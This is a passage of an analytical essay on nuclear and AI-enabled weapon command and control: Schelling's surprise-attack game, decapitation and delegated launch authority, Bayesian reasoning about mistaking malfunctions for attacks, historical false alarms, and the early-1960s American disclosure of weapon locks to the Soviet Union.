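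In the simpler game, he worked through a case in which a state gains when its rival's defences rule out a successful surprise attack. Suppose the chance that the rival attacks by mistake is 0.6. Attacking is then worth 0.2 to the state and waiting only 0.1, so it will attack. The rival foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the rival could never be caught off guard, a surprise attack would gain nothing, so the state would wait and get 0.1 instead of 0.

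Schelling concluded that a state in this position should improve its enemy's alert system at its own expense, if it can. He compared the two countries to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. This passage is the closest these early texts come to the later argument for sharing weapon locks, although Schelling was writing about an alert system.

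### What a reliable command contributes

In the game, use control lowers $P$ directly. Good communications weaken the reaction $k$, since a leader who can ask a distant base what has happened doesn't have to assume the worst. If the headquarters can survive an attack, a surprise attack is less likely to win the war, which lowers the value of trying one. All of this reduces the danger to both sides.

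Reliable command and control also costs money. Schelling noted that for a given number of weapons, a bigger budget might buy more reliable communications and command procedures, while a "skimpy" one might leave gaps for confusion and mischief. An American who wanted the Soviet defence budget to shrink therefore had to consider which part would be cut. But Schelling feared that the same spending might frighten the other side. If the United States spent heavily on protecting its missiles and their communications so that it could react more slowly, the Soviet Union might see only a larger military budget, and the benefit depended on its recognising the purpose.

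The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some support to the theory. Both governments wanted to avoid war, but a Soviet air-defence officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, this convinced Kennedy that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. The historian Arthur Schlesinger wrote that Kennedy was by then less afraid of what Khrushchev intended than of "something going terribly wrong down the line". The episode also shows that unauthorised violence need not lead to war, since Kennedy did not retaliate and the fright may have helped to bring about a settlement.

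A state needs its rival's command to work even more once fighting has begun. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling discusses Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which a nuclear war escalates and whoever is making decisions "lacked the organization to stop it". According to his essay in Daedalus, a government that wants to surrender or accept a truce has to reach the enemy, get its own forces to stop, and prove that they have stopped. The enemy has to decide whether to believe it when even an hour's pause might help one side. If nobody on the losing side can still give orders that its missile crews will obey, even a sincere offer to stop is worthless.

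Backing away from a crisis takes the same abilities. If both sides have put their forces on high alert, the first to stand down may be vulnerable for a while. Schelling proposed that they stand down in step, and that each admit observers who could report home what they saw. Each government would need enough control over its forces to lower their alert level in stages on an agreed schedule.

### Decapitation and delegation

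Military planners have a strong reason to attack an adversary's command and control, despite what this theory recommends. A few headquarters and communication links may control thousands of weapons, so destroying them at the outset looks like an efficient way to disable those weapons. Strategists call this *decapitation*. PD-59, a directive President Carter signed in 1980, included Soviet military command and communications among the targets for American nuclear planning. Jervis thought that the vulnerability of command facilities, even more than missiles with several warheads, almost guaranteed an advantage to whoever struck first at the other's nuclear forces. He wrote that governments could reduce that vulnerability but not eliminate it.

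A government that fears decapitation can bury its headquarters, build spares, or put commanders in aircraft. It can also delegate some of its authority in advance. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes *assertive* command, in which nobody can fire without the leaders' order, from *delegative* command, in which subordinates have the authority and the means to act alone. Assertive command favours the "never" half of the always/never rule, while delegative command favours "always" because subordinates can still fire if the leaders are killed.

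The United States used both. President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president, and his successors kept versions of these instructions. Declassified notes from a White House meeting on October 14, 1968, describe one version. If an attack had killed the president or he could not be found, it called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson approved a revision that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear answer to a conventional attack.

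China perhaps had the clearest interest in that revision, because under the old instructions a Soviet missile launched at Washington by mistake could have led to the destruction of Chinese cities. The Soviet Union had nearly as much to gain, since such an accident might have triggered a full American attack that no living president had ordered. The old instructions were secret, so neither government could have asked for the change. An enemy might have suspected that such orders existed but couldn't have known what they required, so they did little to deter an attack on the American leadership.

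Leaders can also delegate to machines. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders to its missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. Most accounts describe it as only partly automatic. Leaders would activate it in a crisis, the system would monitor for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, and a small crew in a bunker could then launch. In a fully automatic version, no one could delay the launch to check whether the attack was real.

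Fear of decapitation thus works against the interest the theory describes. A state that targets its rival's headquarters gives the rival a reason to delegate launch authority, and perhaps to hand out the codes to its weapon locks, which raises the $P$ that the state itself has to fear. A state should want its rival's command to be both assertive and able to survive. If the rival's central command is easy to destroy, its leaders may decentralise it during a crisis, when the other side least wants them to.

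### Whether to spare the enemy's command

One option is to leave the enemy's command alone, even in war. In his essay for the 1960 issue, Schelling argued for sparing cities because a side can bargain with living people and unspent weapons, but has nothing left to threaten once it has destroyed everything. He did not extend the argument to headquarters, but it fits them well, since bargaining requires leaders on the other side who can negotiate. A rival that expected its leaders to survive would also have less need to delegate authority.

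The case against sparing an enemy's command centers rests on the belief that the war can't be stopped. If the enemy's missiles are already on their way, an intact headquarters will direct the next salvo, and destroying it may save millions of people. Some strategists add that rulers fear for their own lives and their hold on power more than for their cities, so a threat to the leadership may deter them best. Sparing command also brings a loss in any war that the rival starts on purpose, represented by $qG$ in the earlier inequality.

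A more practical difficulty is that the rival has little reason to believe the promise. A missile that can hit a silo can hit a bunker, and outsiders can't inspect a target list. Schelling saw that restraint of this kind brings little benefit unless the enemy notices and understands it. If the rival delegates authority anyway, the state that spared its headquarters has gained only the chance of a negotiated end to the war. That chance may still be worth a great deal if the war began by mistake, but it's worth much less if the rival's leaders wanted the war and expect to win.

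Wanting the rival's command to be hard to destroy is probably the stronger policy, because the command's survival then doesn't depend on anyone's promise. But this means giving up, or at least not pursuing, some ability to win a nuclear war. Jervis observed that early arms control writers rarely said outright that the United States would be better off if Soviet forces were difficult to destroy. Schelling's remarks on submarines are an exception.

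### What later critics added

Jervis accepted that hostile states share military interests, but he called arms control theory "excessively mechanistic". He argued that states start wars for political reasons, and that it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have wanted to call off immediately after it began. The usual analysis compares striking first with striking second and pays too little attention to how each state values continued peace.

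Schelling's game fixes the value of peace at 1, but peace may be worth only 0.6 to a state that is unhappy with the world as it is or expects its position to get worse. If $v$ is the value of peace, waiting is better only if $P < 1-h/v$, so the limit on $P$ falls from 50 per cent to about 17. This state would strike first if the chance of unintended attack were 20 per cent, a risk that a contented state would tolerate. If peace is worth less to the state than a successful surprise attack, it will attack even a rival whose command is perfect.

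Jervis also contrasted the First World War, which suggests that threats and fear can produce a war, with the Second, which suggests that too much reassurance can. Someone thinking of 1939 may prefer that an aggressive rival's forces stay vulnerable. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist, doubted even in 1960 that crisis instability was a likely cause of war, because he thought leaders would usually decide not to launch. But his judgement held only "as long as decision makers are consciously in control of events", so it is another reason to care about command.

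*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) draws on the work of the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that "stability" meant different things to its first users. Wiesner took the idea from engineering and cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Schelling took it from economics. Wilson thinks most of the history of arms control debates after 1960 could be told as disputes over which policies were stabilising. No agreed definition emerged. Calling a better-protected headquarters "stabilising" therefore settles little unless one can also say whose decision it changes and how.

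Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, argues more broadly in the same *Texas National Security Review* essay that Schelling and his colleagues misread the past. Pearl Harbor surprised the US Navy, but American leaders had taken a diplomatic position that made war with Japan very likely. Most historians now think that deliberate political choices, not mobilisation timetables alone, caused the First World War. Gavin also finds Schelling inconsistent. While writing about stability, Schelling also recommended threats that leave something to chance, and in July 1961 he sent Kennedy a paper on using nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis to raise the risk to the Soviet Union.

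America's alliances also made stability harder to maintain. To reassure West Germany, the United States had to suggest that it might use nuclear weapons first, and it bought forces suited to doing so. If it had fully accepted that neither superpower could disarm the other, West Germans might have doubted the promise and wanted their own bomb. In Gavin's account, the superpowers settled their dispute over Berlin through a political bargain in 1963, when the United States still had a large nuclear advantage. Their relations got worse after the arms control treaties of 1972, although he does not say the treaties caused this.

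These criticisms weaken the claim that military technology is a main cause of war. They should lower anyone's estimate of $p_0$, the chance that a rival's weapons do serious unintended harm, at least where that harm is a full-scale war. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that a state benefits when its rival can control its own forces. Gavin mainly criticizes the doctrine that each superpower should leave the other able to destroy it, and a state can reject that doctrine and still prefer that its rival's officers obey orders. His own account of Berlin supports that preference, because the bargain of 1963 was worth making only if each government could get its forces to keep to it.

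## How a malfunction can be mistaken for an attack

In Schelling's game, both sides know the chance that the other will attack. But a government whose ship has just come under fire has to estimate that chance from radar tracks, radio traffic and survivors' reports, often before most of this evidence has arrived. In the strait, the supply ship's government would see the same damage whether the patrol vessel's software had misread a turn or an admiral had ordered an attack.

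### From the fault to the counter-attack

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The essay comes from an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. A crisis may begin with a technical failure or with a government's decision, but other states see only what the weapon does and the damage that follows. A finer division is useful here because AI affects each part of a crisis differently.

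Engineers can usually reproduce an ordinary software bug, but the owner of a misbehaving AI model may never learn why it misbehaved. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that even an autonomous system that follows its programming exactly can do something its commander would not have wanted. A human captain can act sensibly on an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". If a machine cannot, its owner may search for a malfunction and honestly report that there wasn't one.

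The victim then has to find out what happened, and AI can introduce errors here too. For example, an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded. Schuler (2026) adds in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made a bad guess look like ordinary intelligence. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen armed Americans seize its ship on their officers' orders, with no sign that a chatbot was involved.

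The victim must next work out who was responsible. A patrol vessel flies a flag, but several countries may operate the same model of drone, and a hacker may be steering it. Even if the victim identifies the owner, it still has to guess whether the owner meant to attack. The number of weapons involved is a clue, because accidents tend to happen one at a time. The number is less useful when a whole fleet runs the same software, because a single odd radar reflection could cause every vessel that encounters it to malfunction.

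The victim's time to decide depends on what it fears will come next. A government may have days after an isolated shooting at sea, but it has only minutes if it thinks missiles are on the way. Chinese writers have speculated about a battlefield "singularity", and American ones about "hyperwar", in which fighting becomes too fast for people to follow. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a military that expects its adversary to act at machine speed will try to keep up, even though current systems are neither robust nor easy to interpret.

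If the victim's escort ship is also autonomous, it may return fire within a second. The patrol vessel, which had wrongly concluded that it was under attack, would then really be under attack. Its later decisions to shoot may all be correct by its own rules, and both vessels' logs will show incoming fire. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the fear that such exchanges of fire could produce "flash wars". The name recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading during a crash, but nobody has the authority to suspend a battle between two hostile navies.

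Finally, the owner reacts to the counter-attack. It never ordered the first shot and may not know that its weapon fired one. An uncrewed vessel has no captain to radio home, and if someone has jammed its link, headquarters may learn of the incident only when the victim strikes back. The owner would then see what looks like an unprovoked attack and face the same decision the victim faced. Good command and control helps the victim because it lets the owner find out in time that its weapon fired first.

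### What the victim should believe

A simple calculation shows how far a strike should persuade its victim that a war has begun. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival will attack in a given week, and that an attack would produce the observed strike with probability 0.9. Let $m$ be the chance that a malfunction produces the same strike in a week without an attack. If $\pi$ is the chance of an attack before the strike, Bayes' theorem gives the chance afterwards:

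$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{strike})=\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+m\,(1-\pi)}$$

Over 10,000 such weeks, the rival attacks in 100, and 90 of those attacks produce the strike. If $m$ is 0.001, malfunctions produce about 10 more strikes in the other 9,900 weeks. About 90 of the 100 strikes are therefore attacks, and the victim should be about 90 per cent sure that it is at war. If $m$ is 0.05, malfunctions produce 495 strikes while attacks still produce 90, so the victim should be only about 15 per cent sure.

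In a crisis, the chance of an attack, as estimated before the strike, might rise to 20 per cent. The less reliable weapon then produces 1,800 strikes from attacks and 400 from malfunctions, so the victim of a strike should be 82 per cent sure that it was an attack.

| Malfunction rate per week | Belief in an attack, calm week | Belief in an attack, crisis week | Malfunctions per 1,000 crisis weeks |
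|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 99.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 65% | 98% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 82% | 40 |

When malfunctions are rare, the victim is more likely to mistake one for an attack, because it has little reason to suspect a malfunction. A high malfunction rate is still far more dangerous in a crisis. At every rate in the table, a government in a crisis should think an attack more likely than not, so it will probably misread any malfunction that occurs, and the least reliable weapon malfunctions 50 times as often as the most reliable one.

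In calm weeks, a modest improvement in control can make retaliation more likely. Suppose the victim retaliates whenever it thinks an incident is more likely than not to be an attack. At a malfunction rate of 0.05 a week, it would suffer a malfunction about every 20 weeks and never retaliate. If the owner cut the rate to 0.005, a malfunction would happen only about once in four years, but the victim would retaliate because it would see a 65 per cent chance of an attack. This counts against the premise that better control always makes serious harm less likely. The effect is probably small in practice, because few governments would go to war in peacetime on those odds, and no neighbour would tolerate a deadly accident every 20 weeks.

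The example also assumes that the victim knows the malfunction rate. If the true rate is 0.05 but the victim believes it is 0.001, the victim will be 90 per cent sure of an attack after each strike in calm times, and will be wrong about 85 per cent of the time. This gives the owner of an unreliable weapon a reason to publish the weapon's accident record, although this would be embarrassing and would help enemies exploit its faults. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, notes that militaries have too little data on real AI failures to calculate the probabilities. He proposes that they log errors by type and effect.

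A victim can badly misread a malfunction when its adversary's weapons share software. Suppose three patrol vessels fire in the same week, and each malfunctions in 5 per cent of weeks. If their faults were independent, all three would malfunction together about once in 8,000 weeks, and the victim should be 99 per cent sure of an attack. But if they run identical software and always fail together, three shots are no stronger evidence of an attack than one, and the victim should be only 15 per cent sure. A victim that does not know how the fleet's software works cannot tell which figure to use.

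### 1983, 1995 and 2022

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said the odds had seemed to him about even. He doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not detected anything. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

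On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached them. The alert went to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Analysts disagree about how seriously Russia's leaders took the threat.

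The third case involved a real weapon. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India admitted the launch on March 11 and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India's air force dismissed three officers after finding that they had not followed standard procedures.

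None of these events looked much like an attack. Five missiles were too few, the Norwegian rocket was flying the wrong way, and India was unlikely to begin a war with one missile that had no live warhead. Neither Russia in 1995 nor Pakistan in 2022 was in a crisis that would have made an attack seem likely. But in 1983, Soviet relations with Washington were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the satellite alarm. Petrov's doubts therefore mattered more than they would have in a calmer year.

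Luck played some part in these outcomes. The Indian missile could have hit an apartment block or an airliner. Petrov doubted the satellite warning, but another officer or an automated relay might have passed it up unchanged. The satellite alarm and the Norwegian rocket also show that better control over a rival's weapons can't prevent every misreading, because no American weapon had malfunctioned in either case. The Soviet Union needed a better warning system, and Russia needed to get Norway's advance notice of the launch to its radar operators.

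### What accidents and a wargame add

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, who also wrote *Keep your enemies safer*, compares three explanations for military accidents. The "normal accidents" theory holds that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will sooner or later fail in ways that nobody can prevent. Researchers who study "high reliability organizations" reply that some institutions, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine force, have run hazardous technology safely through experience and a strong safety culture. Ding thinks both groups start too late, after the software has reached the troops. He argues that many dangerous choices come earlier, when officials and contractors decide what to build without consulting the people who will use it.

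He tests this on four American cases:

- In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.
- In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq war.
- In 2017, the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors.
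- In 2021, the US military used and upgraded software from Kessel Run, an air force software unit, during the airlift from Kabul.

In each case, Ding traces the sequence of decisions and asks which theory fits it best. He finds that the three accidents had roots in the first software specifications and in weak contact between developers and crews. He concludes that Kessel Run's developers reduced the risk by repeatedly revising their software in response to users. Since all four cases are American and only one is a success, the study cannot show how often such faults occur. But it gives reason to doubt that a navy with disciplined crews must have reliable weapons.

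Ding also describes a fault that experts understood before it killed anyone. During the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. The battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Specialists had already written a fix but had not treated it as urgent, because they doubted crews would leave the computer running for so long.

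The investigation of the *McCain* collision is especially worrying for a foreign government trying to interpret an incident. The Navy first blamed the crew, and investigators pointed to the ship's navigation software only later. If the destroyer had hit a Chinese warship, the United States might have given China a false explanation in good faith and then had to correct it. China could easily have taken the correction as proof that the first explanation was a lie.

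None of Ding's cases pits one autonomous force against another. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame that did. The players fought a conventional conflict with forces that included autonomous systems, and they could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. They used that choice to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

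Signalling makes the danger worse. In the Bayesian example, a player who gives his weapons more autonomy to show that he is serious raises the victim's estimate of the chance of an attack. He probably also raises the malfunction rate, since people have less time to correct mistakes. These effects push the victim's belief that an incident was an attack in opposite directions, but both make a misread malfunction more likely when tensions are high.

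Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. A human captain may notice that an opposing ship has turned away and lowered its guns, but software can interpret that gesture only if someone has specified what it means. This is one reason crewed forces may be better for deterrence. The game shows that players who don't want to escalate can still choose settings that lead to escalation, though a single exploratory game can't show how likely that would be in a real conflict.

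### Whether accidents start wars

Some historians and political scientists doubt that this often leads to war. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war is accidental, although leaders often fail to foresee how long or bloody it will be. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three interstate wars since 1816 that began because one side struck to forestall an attack it thought was imminent. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual weapons technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence and seldom cause it.

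Past accidents partly support sceptics who doubt that a malfunction would start a war. Pakistan did not attack India after an Indian missile was accidentally fired into its territory in 2022. Iran called the American downing of its airliner in July 1988 deliberate, but it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month, and some historians think it did so partly because it feared a wider war with the United States. A state may therefore back down even when it mistakes an accident for an attack.

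Misreading an event as an attack has helped bring about some wars. On February 15, 1898, the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. Later investigators thought a coal fire on board was the more likely cause. On August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and within days Congress gave him broad authority to use force.

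The accidents influenced when American leaders acted against Spain and in Vietnam, and how much public support they had. Sceptics can answer that the United States already had a serious quarrel with Spain and was already involved in Vietnam, so leaders who wanted to act would have found another occasion. That may be true of both wars, but in a crisis that might otherwise have passed, delay could have prevented war altogether. Researchers who classify wars by their main cause will list such a war under the quarrel, which partly explains why they record so few "accidental wars".

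The RAND study also found that deterrence is most likely to fail when several technologies together aggravate older sources of conflict, and warned that this might happen over the next two decades. If the sceptics are broadly right, a malfunction usually does modest harm in calm times and great harm in a crisis, when governments already have reasons to fight. Reliability is then worth most in a crisis, and the case in which a moderately reliable weapon is more convincing in peacetime matters less.

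### Explaining an accident to the other side

The victim can reduce the risk of mistaking a malfunction for an attack without changing the rival's weapons. It can use two kinds of sensor that make different mistakes, as the Soviet Union did with satellites and ground radar, and it can build forces that survive long enough for someone to check. It can also arrange for the rival to tell it quickly when something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of one of its own nuclear weapons.

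A communication channel helps only if states use it. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it promptly of the stray missile. Their agreement to give advance notice of missile tests covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles, and a state cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

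The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, had the same uncertainties in its first two months. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models caused a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of November 17, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's description also fits a runaway chatbot better than an armed vessel, which might fall under the separate military talks on crisis communication. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

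In the Brookings essay, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests that the two governments could agree on a list of failure types and on standard procedures for contacting each other when an AI-enabled weapon does something unintended. They could also agree on ways to verify that a voice or message is genuine, since AI can now imitate a president on the telephone. Kahl also proposes requiring a person to approve any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one navy's ships shadow another's. This rule would cover the patrol vessel in the strait.

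A message saying "that was an accident" has limited value, because an attacker could send it too. Suppose the weapon's owner would send it after 95 per cent of malfunctions and, to deceive the victim, after half of its attacks. In the crisis example, the message lowers the victim's belief in an attack only from 82 per cent to 70. Sun Chenghao therefore wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a malfunction from an attack. Sensor logs might do this, but they could also reveal how the weapon finds its targets.

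The owner can offer better evidence of a malfunction by ordering its other vessels back to port in view of the victim, which an attacker would be reluctant to do. If owners would order a recall after 95 per cent of malfunctions but only 5 per cent of attacks, seeing one lowers the victim's estimate of the probability of an attack from 82 per cent to 19 per cent. But the owner can offer this evidence only if its vessels obey the recall. If they don't, even an honest government may appear to be continuing an attack.

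## How the United States told the Soviet Union about weapon locks, 1961 to 1963

American officials first wanted locks on nuclear weapons because of their allies, and only later thought about the Soviet Union. Between 1961 and 1963, they told Soviet leaders through a magazine article, a speech and two sets of conversations that the United States was putting coded locks on its warheads. They hoped the Soviet Union would do the same.

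### Weapons in allied hands

Harold Agnew met the lone sentry on the runway in November or December 1960, while touring NATO bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. American law allowed allied forces to own aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but the United States had to keep possession of the warheads. The committee discussed what its members had seen at a closed hearing in September 1962, shortly before General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, left to command NATO's forces in Europe (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, told Lemnitzer that the allies held some of the weapons for all practical purposes, that the United States had only "token custody", and that "the fiction of possession exists".

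Holifield worried most about countries with unstable governments or strong communist parties, where spies might reach the weapons or officers might seize them in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". During the tour, Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control that Americans would keep. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, was travelling with the group, and the Commission's laboratories soon started work on one.

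The committee's report reached President Kennedy in February 1961, a month after he took office. The State Department's *List of Documents* records a conversation on February 21 about the "safety and stability of nuclear weapons". Those present included Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Albert Wohlstetter of RAND.

That same year, the *Saturday Evening Post*, one of the most widely read American magazines, published an article on the control of nuclear weapons, prepared with the Pentagon's help. Soviet diplomats could buy the magazine at a newsstand and read about American worries and precautions. They could not read about a finished programme, because Kennedy had not yet ordered any locks.

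On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks installed. The White House papers give August 1964 as the end date for installation. The weapons they cover include bombs for attack aircraft on American carriers in European waters, but not the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could carry and fire. It was left out because it was too small to lock easily and might be used very near the front.

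Congress and the military both thought this went too far. Holifield's committee had wanted a safeguard against saboteurs and spies in allied countries, and several members had written in May to oppose treating all NATO weapons alike. Holifield saw no need for locks on American ships, where only Americans could reach the weapons. Lemnitzer agreed that locks were useful in some places, but he expected communications to be unreliable in a nuclear war. He feared that American troops would be unable to fire their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that had the codes. He said a hurried device could leave them "disarmed in effect". His fear was reasonable, since the touring members had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

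### Who could fire in Cuba

A month after the hearing, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs could not show who had authority to fire the missiles. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, worked out much of this from Russian and East European sources.

General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island, never had authority to use nuclear weapons on his own. In September, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, considered letting him fire short-range nuclear missiles at American invaders if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence. Malinovsky's staff drafted the order, but he decided not to sign it. In cables on October 22 and 25, he forbade Pliev to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's explicit permission.

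On October 26, Pliev asked for more freedom anyway. The contents of his cable are unknown, but Kramer infers from Moscow's reply and later testimony that Pliev wanted to move warheads closer to the missiles and wanted authority to prepare the short-range missiles for launch if American troops landed. Moscow refused both requests. Fidel Castro, meanwhile, urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev had earlier seriously considered putting the short-range nuclear missiles under Castro's command.

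The warheads had no locks, but if Pliev had decided to disobey, he would have needed other people to disobey with him. The warheads were stored separately, and Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the store, later said that his men could release them only after receiving their own codes from Moscow. Another Soviet general claimed in 1994 that Pliev had ordered some warheads out of storage without permission. Beloborodov denied that any had moved, and the general then told Kramer he could not be certain.

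When a Soviet crew shot down the American U-2 on October 27, Khrushchev mistakenly thought that Castro had ordered Soviet troops to fire. The Soviet government could hardly have given the United States a reliable explanation while its own leader was wrong about who had given the order.

American officials did not learn about Malinovsky's unsigned order, or that warheads for the short-range missiles had reached Cuba, until about thirty years later. Their concern about Soviet control in 1962 was therefore partly guesswork, though it turned out to be reasonable.

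Kennedy had similar doubts about his own side. On October 22, he had the Joint Chiefs tell the American officers guarding Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy that nobody was to fire them without his order, even after a Soviet attack. The officers were to disable the missiles if anyone tried. The locks would have helped, but they weren't ready. Even the smallest programme Wiesner had proposed to the White House, covering only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, would have taken until June 1963.

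### Whether to tell Moscow

The president, the Pentagon and Congress had kept the locks secret. Deliberately telling the Soviet Union about them was a separate decision, and Ding describes arguments for and against it.

The argument for telling the Soviet Union about the locks was that doing so would make the United States safer. Soviet leaders had as much reason as Kennedy to stop an officer from firing without orders, so they were likely to use a good method if they knew of one.

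One argument against telling the Soviet Union about the locks was that they might make it more dangerous in a crisis. If Soviet leaders were confident that nobody could fire a missile without their order, they might put the whole missile force on full alert more readily. The other was the political risk that the public would object to the government helping an enemy manage its nuclear weapons, especially so soon after the Soviet Union had put some in Cuba.

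The worry about alerts was consistent with Soviet practice. According to Kramer, the Soviet Union had long relied on keeping warheads for its short-range weapons apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. This was cumbersome, but it kept the weapons under control, and locks would give the Soviets less reason to do it. An American planner might well have preferred that they keep the warheads separate, since moving them takes time and spy planes may notice.

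But the Cuban crisis had also shown that governments will put their forces on alert even without locks. The United States put its bombers and long-range missiles on their highest alert of the Cold War, although Kennedy's programme had barely begun and covered only weapons committed to NATO. The Soviet Union kept its forces on alert until November 21. Leaders frightened enough to want their missiles ready will probably ready them with or without locks, and both countries are then safer if the missiles are locked. The objection is stronger for a milder crisis, in which a leader might hold back for fear of losing control of the weapons.

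American officials decided to tell the Soviet Union mainly because the danger they wanted to reduce already existed, while the possible harm from telling depended on a guess about how Soviet leaders would behave once they had locks. Officials could also explain the principle without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads, and the United States would lose almost nothing if Soviet leaders ignored the idea.

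The administration was already making this kind of comparison elsewhere. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearings *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), William Foster, the head of the government's new arms control agency, defended a proposed ban on nuclear tests. He accepted that the Soviet Union might cheat, but he thought unlimited testing was the greater danger to American security. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, who soon became the main public voice on locks, also attended.

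The political objection affected how officials told the Soviet Union about the locks more than whether they did. An announced programme of help for Soviet missile forces would have been easy to attack. It was much harder to object to an American official describing American precautions to an American audience, even if he hoped that people in Moscow would read the speech. Officials also had to consider the allies, who might be offended to learn that Congress thought their colonels could steal a bomb. Three months before McNaughton discussed the locks in public, Holifield had assured Lemnitzer that his committee handled the whole matter in secret and had no wish to "break into print".

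### Ann Arbor, Dubrovnik and Chicago

McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor, was a friend of Thomas Schelling, whose work on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack had appeared two years earlier. He came to the Pentagon in 1961 to work on arms control. In December 1962 he spoke at the International Arms Control Symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Senator Humphrey addressed the last general session on December 20 (*Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*, 1962). Lazarus and Silverman covered the conference in *Conference Hears Arms Strategies* for the student newspaper, which put "McNaughton Explains Military Restraints" on its front page.

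In his speech, McNaughton presented the locks as one of several ways the United States restrained its own forces for the sake of stability. Anyone in Moscow who read it would learn that the United States had a technical way to stop its officers from using a nuclear weapon without orders, and that it regarded this as good for both sides.

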